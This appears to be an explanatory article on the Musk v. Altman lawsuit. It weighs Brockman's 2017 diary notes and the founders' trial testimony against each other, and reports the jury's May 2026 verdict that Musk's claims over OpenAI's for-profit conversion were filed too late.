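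After the meeting Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The first line suited Musk's lawyers well, because his slogan at the trial was that it's not OK to steal a charity. Brockman testified that he had been thinking about whether to force Musk off the board, which they didn't do. OpenAI supports this with another line from the same entry, in which Brockman noted Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out".

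Later events differed from what Brockman had condemned because Musk left by his own choice, and both Zilis and Altman told him about the capped-profit company that followed. But the other founders still ended up with a for-profit that didn't include him.

Brockman's worry about stealing the nonprofit from *Musk* is also a little strange, because a charity doesn't belong to its largest donor. In the published extracts, Brockman feels guilty about a colleague but doesn't ask whether converting the nonprofit would wrong the public, for whom the founders had said they were building AGI.

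### Altman when Musk wasn't reading

The November notes also reveal more about Altman, about whom the 2024 emails revealed little. In September he had told Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" About six weeks later, according to Brockman's notes, he told Brockman and Sutskever that if they were "not gonna be happy with the non-profit, let's figure out the b-corp". He had "weakly held views", but they mattered much less to him than keeping them both happy and undistracted.

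Altman could have been enthusiastic about the nonprofit and still willing to give it up, so he didn't necessarily lie to Musk. But Musk would have learned something important if he had heard the second statement. Altman seems to have treated the nonprofit as one way to keep a good team working, and he was ready to replace it if the team preferred another structure.

Nothing in these lines suggests he wanted a company in order to get rich. He doesn't mention safety either. He told the others that he would like Musk to stay on the board and that he didn't want to "go to war", which you wouldn't expect from a man plotting to take the lab away from Musk.

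### Why a diary is better evidence than a letter, and how it misleads

The founders had reason to flatter Musk when they wrote to him, a motive mostly absent from a diary. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes two messages sent to Musk on 1 January 2018. Sutskever thanked him and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Brockman told him that "it's an honor to work alongside you". Eight weeks earlier, Brockman had written in his diary that they wanted Musk out. He may have both admired Musk and wanted to be rid of him, but he expressed only the admiration in his message.

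Brockman also wrote his 2017 diary notes seven years before Musk sued, so he couldn't have shaped them to suit the lawsuit. Everyone who testified in 2026 knew what would help their side.

People use diaries to try out thoughts, including ones they soon reject. Brockman's question about reaching $1 billion doesn't show that he had decided to pursue it. In his notes of 6 November, he wanted Musk out, then described a meeting with him as "definitely the best this meeting could have gone", and then thought it would be wrong to convert without him. Either side could present one of these moods as his settled intention.

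It can also be hard to tell whose views the notes record. Brockman mixed his own thoughts with what others told him, and OpenAI had to color some lines purple to mark them as Musk's words. When Brockman wrote "we", he may have been speaking for Sutskever, for Altman, or mostly for himself. Lawyers also chose the extracts, as they had chosen the emails.

This is also somewhat unfair to Brockman, who looks worse than his colleagues partly because he wrote more down. Musk, Altman and Sutskever may have had equally selfish thoughts that autumn.

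### How the journal changed the case

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had considered the founding emails before the journal came out, when she refused in March 2025 to stop OpenAI's conversion during the case. Musk needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use them for the purpose he intended. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that she called that question a "toss-up". She found the emails "highly suggestive" of altruistic motives, but not enough by themselves to show that he would probably win.

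OpenAI then asked the judge to end the case without a trial. To refuse, she needed only to find a real dispute that a jury could decide either way, which is a much lower standard. She refused in January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw prints as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). She did not find that Brockman had deceived him. The same blog noted that the notes can also be read innocently.

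She compared the notes with what Musk had heard in September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* pointed to Zilis's email telling him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". The comparison is fair, but the doubts came about six weeks after the assurance, so Brockman could have meant it at the time.

When OpenAI raised the question of timing, the judge said it affected Musk's damages or the filing deadline, not whether he had a claim. Timing matters more for judging the founders' motives. An expert named Brunson told Fortune that a donor can get around the usual limits on suing a charity by proving that somebody lied to him when he gave. Musk had stopped his regular donations by November 2017, though he kept paying for the office that OpenAI shared with Neuralink until 2020. So the journal has little bearing on why he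 gave most of the money. It also can't show what Altman intended when he first wrote to Musk in 2015.

### What the founders said under oath

Musk began testifying on 28 April 2026. "OpenAI exists because Larry Page called me a speciesist," he told the court, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). He said Altman was not well known in 2015 but agreed with him about AI safety, and that this was very important to him. His account is consistent with the early emails, in which both men call AI a great danger. It also supports the critics who thought the project grew out of a personal quarrel.

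Other exhibits hurt Musk's claim to have been the nonprofit's protector. In June 2017, when he hired Karpathy for Tesla, he wrote that OpenAI's people were "gonna want to kill me". In October he told a Neuralink co-founder that he could hire "directly from OpenAI". That same month, according to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to poach anyone. Readers in 2024 had noticed that Musk supported a for-profit when he expected to run it. These emails make him look worse because he was taking staff from a charity while he sat on its board.

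Altman testified on 12 May that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI and that Musk was not a good fit for the company, OPB reported. This adds only a little support to the 2024 reading of the control email, because Sutskever and Brockman had put the principle in writing nine years earlier, when doing so risked losing Musk's money, and Altman stated it in a trial where it helped his defense. The November notes are better evidence that he didn't object to Musk's involvement itself, since he wanted Musk to stay on the board.

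Molo spent much of his cross-examination on Altman's honesty. He asked whether Altman always told the truth, and Altman answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. These answers added little to what the 2015 letters show.

Brockman repeated on the stand that nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". His account of the August 2017 meeting suggests he already held this view then. He said that when the others refused to give Musk control, Musk thought quietly for several minutes, said "I decline", grabbed the painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had brought him and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. "I thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said. If he remembered it correctly, the founders were resisting Musk's control weeks before they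 sent the control email. Zilis's notes of 28 August, which list one-person control as the sticking point, support his account.

But Brockman also gave a reason that is not in the email. "He did not and does not know AI," he said of Musk, and he described Musk dismissing an early demonstration of the software that would become ChatGPT. Brockman thought it was critical to avoid that sort of misjudgement. This changes the 2024 reading somewhat. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they feared what he might do with AGI, and Brockman now says they also doubted he could run the lab well enough to build it.

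Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, as Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. His testimony is consistent with his journal, in which he decides not to say he is committed, but less consistent with Zilis's September email, which Musk could reasonably have taken as an assurance.

Molo then asked why Brockman, who had once wondered how to reach $1 billion, didn't give the other $29 billion to the charity. Brockman answered that OpenAI's nonprofit now held more than $150 billion of the company's shares. Molo also brought up emails in which Brockman said he would donate $100,000 to OpenAI, which he never did. In November 2017 Brockman had asked much the same thing about Musk in his journal, wondering why Musk wouldn't put his own money on the line if he really thought AGI would "change everything".

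Zilis testified that the founders had considered more than 20 variations of the plan for a company. That makes it harder to believe that anyone in 2017, including Musk, thought the legal form must not change. It also makes any single proposal weaker evidence of what its author wanted.

Brockman's notes are more informative about Sutskever's part in the founding than the testimony journalists reported, which mostly concerned Altman's conduct before his dismissal in 2023. On 6 November 2017 Sutskever told the others that, "if i'm truly honest", he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. He was also the one who thought it would be immoral to push Musk out. Readers in 2024 tended to consider him the most sincere of the four, and the notes support that view, though he too wanted a company.

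After the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that only Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. Savitt said every other witness who addressed the point contradicted Musk, including those Musk called. Savitt was describing a case he had won, and some of those witnesses were defendants. But Zilis has four children with Musk and had joined his lawsuit in 2024, so she had strong reasons to support him if she could.

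### The verdict of 18 May 2026

MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that in January the judge let four claims against OpenAI go forward: fraud, constructive fraud (roughly, a misleading breach of duty that doesn't require intent to deceive), breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Only the last two reached the jury. Musk alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had diverted charitable gifts from their purpose and unfairly profited from doing so. Microsoft faced a single claim of helping them. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

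The nine-member jury was only advisory, so the judge had the final decision. She had also split the trial into two phases, with the second to decide remedies if Musk won the first, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

The verdict form had eight questions. The first ones concerned whether Musk had sued too late, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) pointed out that the answer could make the rest unnecessary. Musk had filed in federal court in August 2024, and the law gave him three years for the charitable trust claim, so that claim was timely only if he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years.

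Musk testified that he had realized what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this convenient and thought the jurors hadn't paid it much attention. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument with "Just remember the tweet", referring to a 2020 post in which Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never called him to object to the partnership.

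On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims were filed too late. They didn't rule separately on the claim against Microsoft, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. They also didn't consider OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense that Musk had forfeited his claim by hiring away its staff to build a rival. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

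Musk called the decision a calendar technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as The Decoder (2026) reported. The judge suggested that he would struggle there, because when he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on facts. By 22 May Musk had asked her for permission to appeal before his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him and xAI were resolved, and OpenAI had opposed the request. No decision on the appeal is known as of December 2026.

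### What the jury didn't decide

The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had kept their promises, so the verdict is compatible with both the best and the worst readings of the founders' conduct.

Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. Savitt said the jury had found that Musk told "stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had unquestionably stolen a charity: "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

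Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy made a better argument, telling The American Lawyer that the deadline and the merits largely overlapped. OpenAI argued on both points that Musk had known for many years that the mission would take billions of dollars and had pushed for a for-profit himself. If the jurors accepted that, they probably doubted that he had been deceived about the need for a company. But the 2020 tweet alone could have persuaded them that he had sued too late.

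Even a verdict on the merits would have left much of the argument about the founders' sincerity unsettled. The jury wasn't considering the fraud claims, which depended most directly on what the founders intended. When Musk's lawyers asked what Stuart Russell could discuss on the stand, the judge said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the jurors weren't going to decide whether the founders had taken the danger of AI seriously.

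### How opinions changed

Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document had appeared. The judge said the case depended on "who the jurors are going to believe". After two years of disclosures, the emails remained inconclusive, and the journal, which had looked damaging in January, needed almost as much interpretation.

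In Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026), the journalist Max Chafkin wrote that both sides seemed to be surrendering the "moral high ground". Musk and Brockman had used the same phrase in 2017 and 2018 to describe something OpenAI needed to keep.

In April 2025, before the journal was public, twelve former employees asked the court to hear their view that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of a policy that made departing employees promise never to criticize the company. That is a serious charge, but it concerns how Altman ran OpenAI later. Staff can be right that he misled them without knowing what he intended in 2015. Their complaint also depends on the nonprofit having mattered to the people who joined it, and Brockman's and Altman's readiness to replace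 it in 2017 makes that complaint more painful.

For critics concerned with AI risk, Brockman's journal is most relevant to the LessWrong commenter's claim that powerful people never sit down to reason about consequences. Such reasoning is much more likely to appear in a private journal than in an email to a donor. In the published extracts, Brockman does reason about consequences, and with some conscience, but mainly those for Musk, the lab's funding and his own career. The one clear statement about danger in the notes OpenAI released comes from Sutskever, who suggested in the September 2017 call with Musk that the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

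This should make the commenter's view only slightly more plausible. If Brockman wrote a page worrying about losing control of an AGI, OpenAI might have liked to publish it, but the company was answering particular quotations about the nonprofit.
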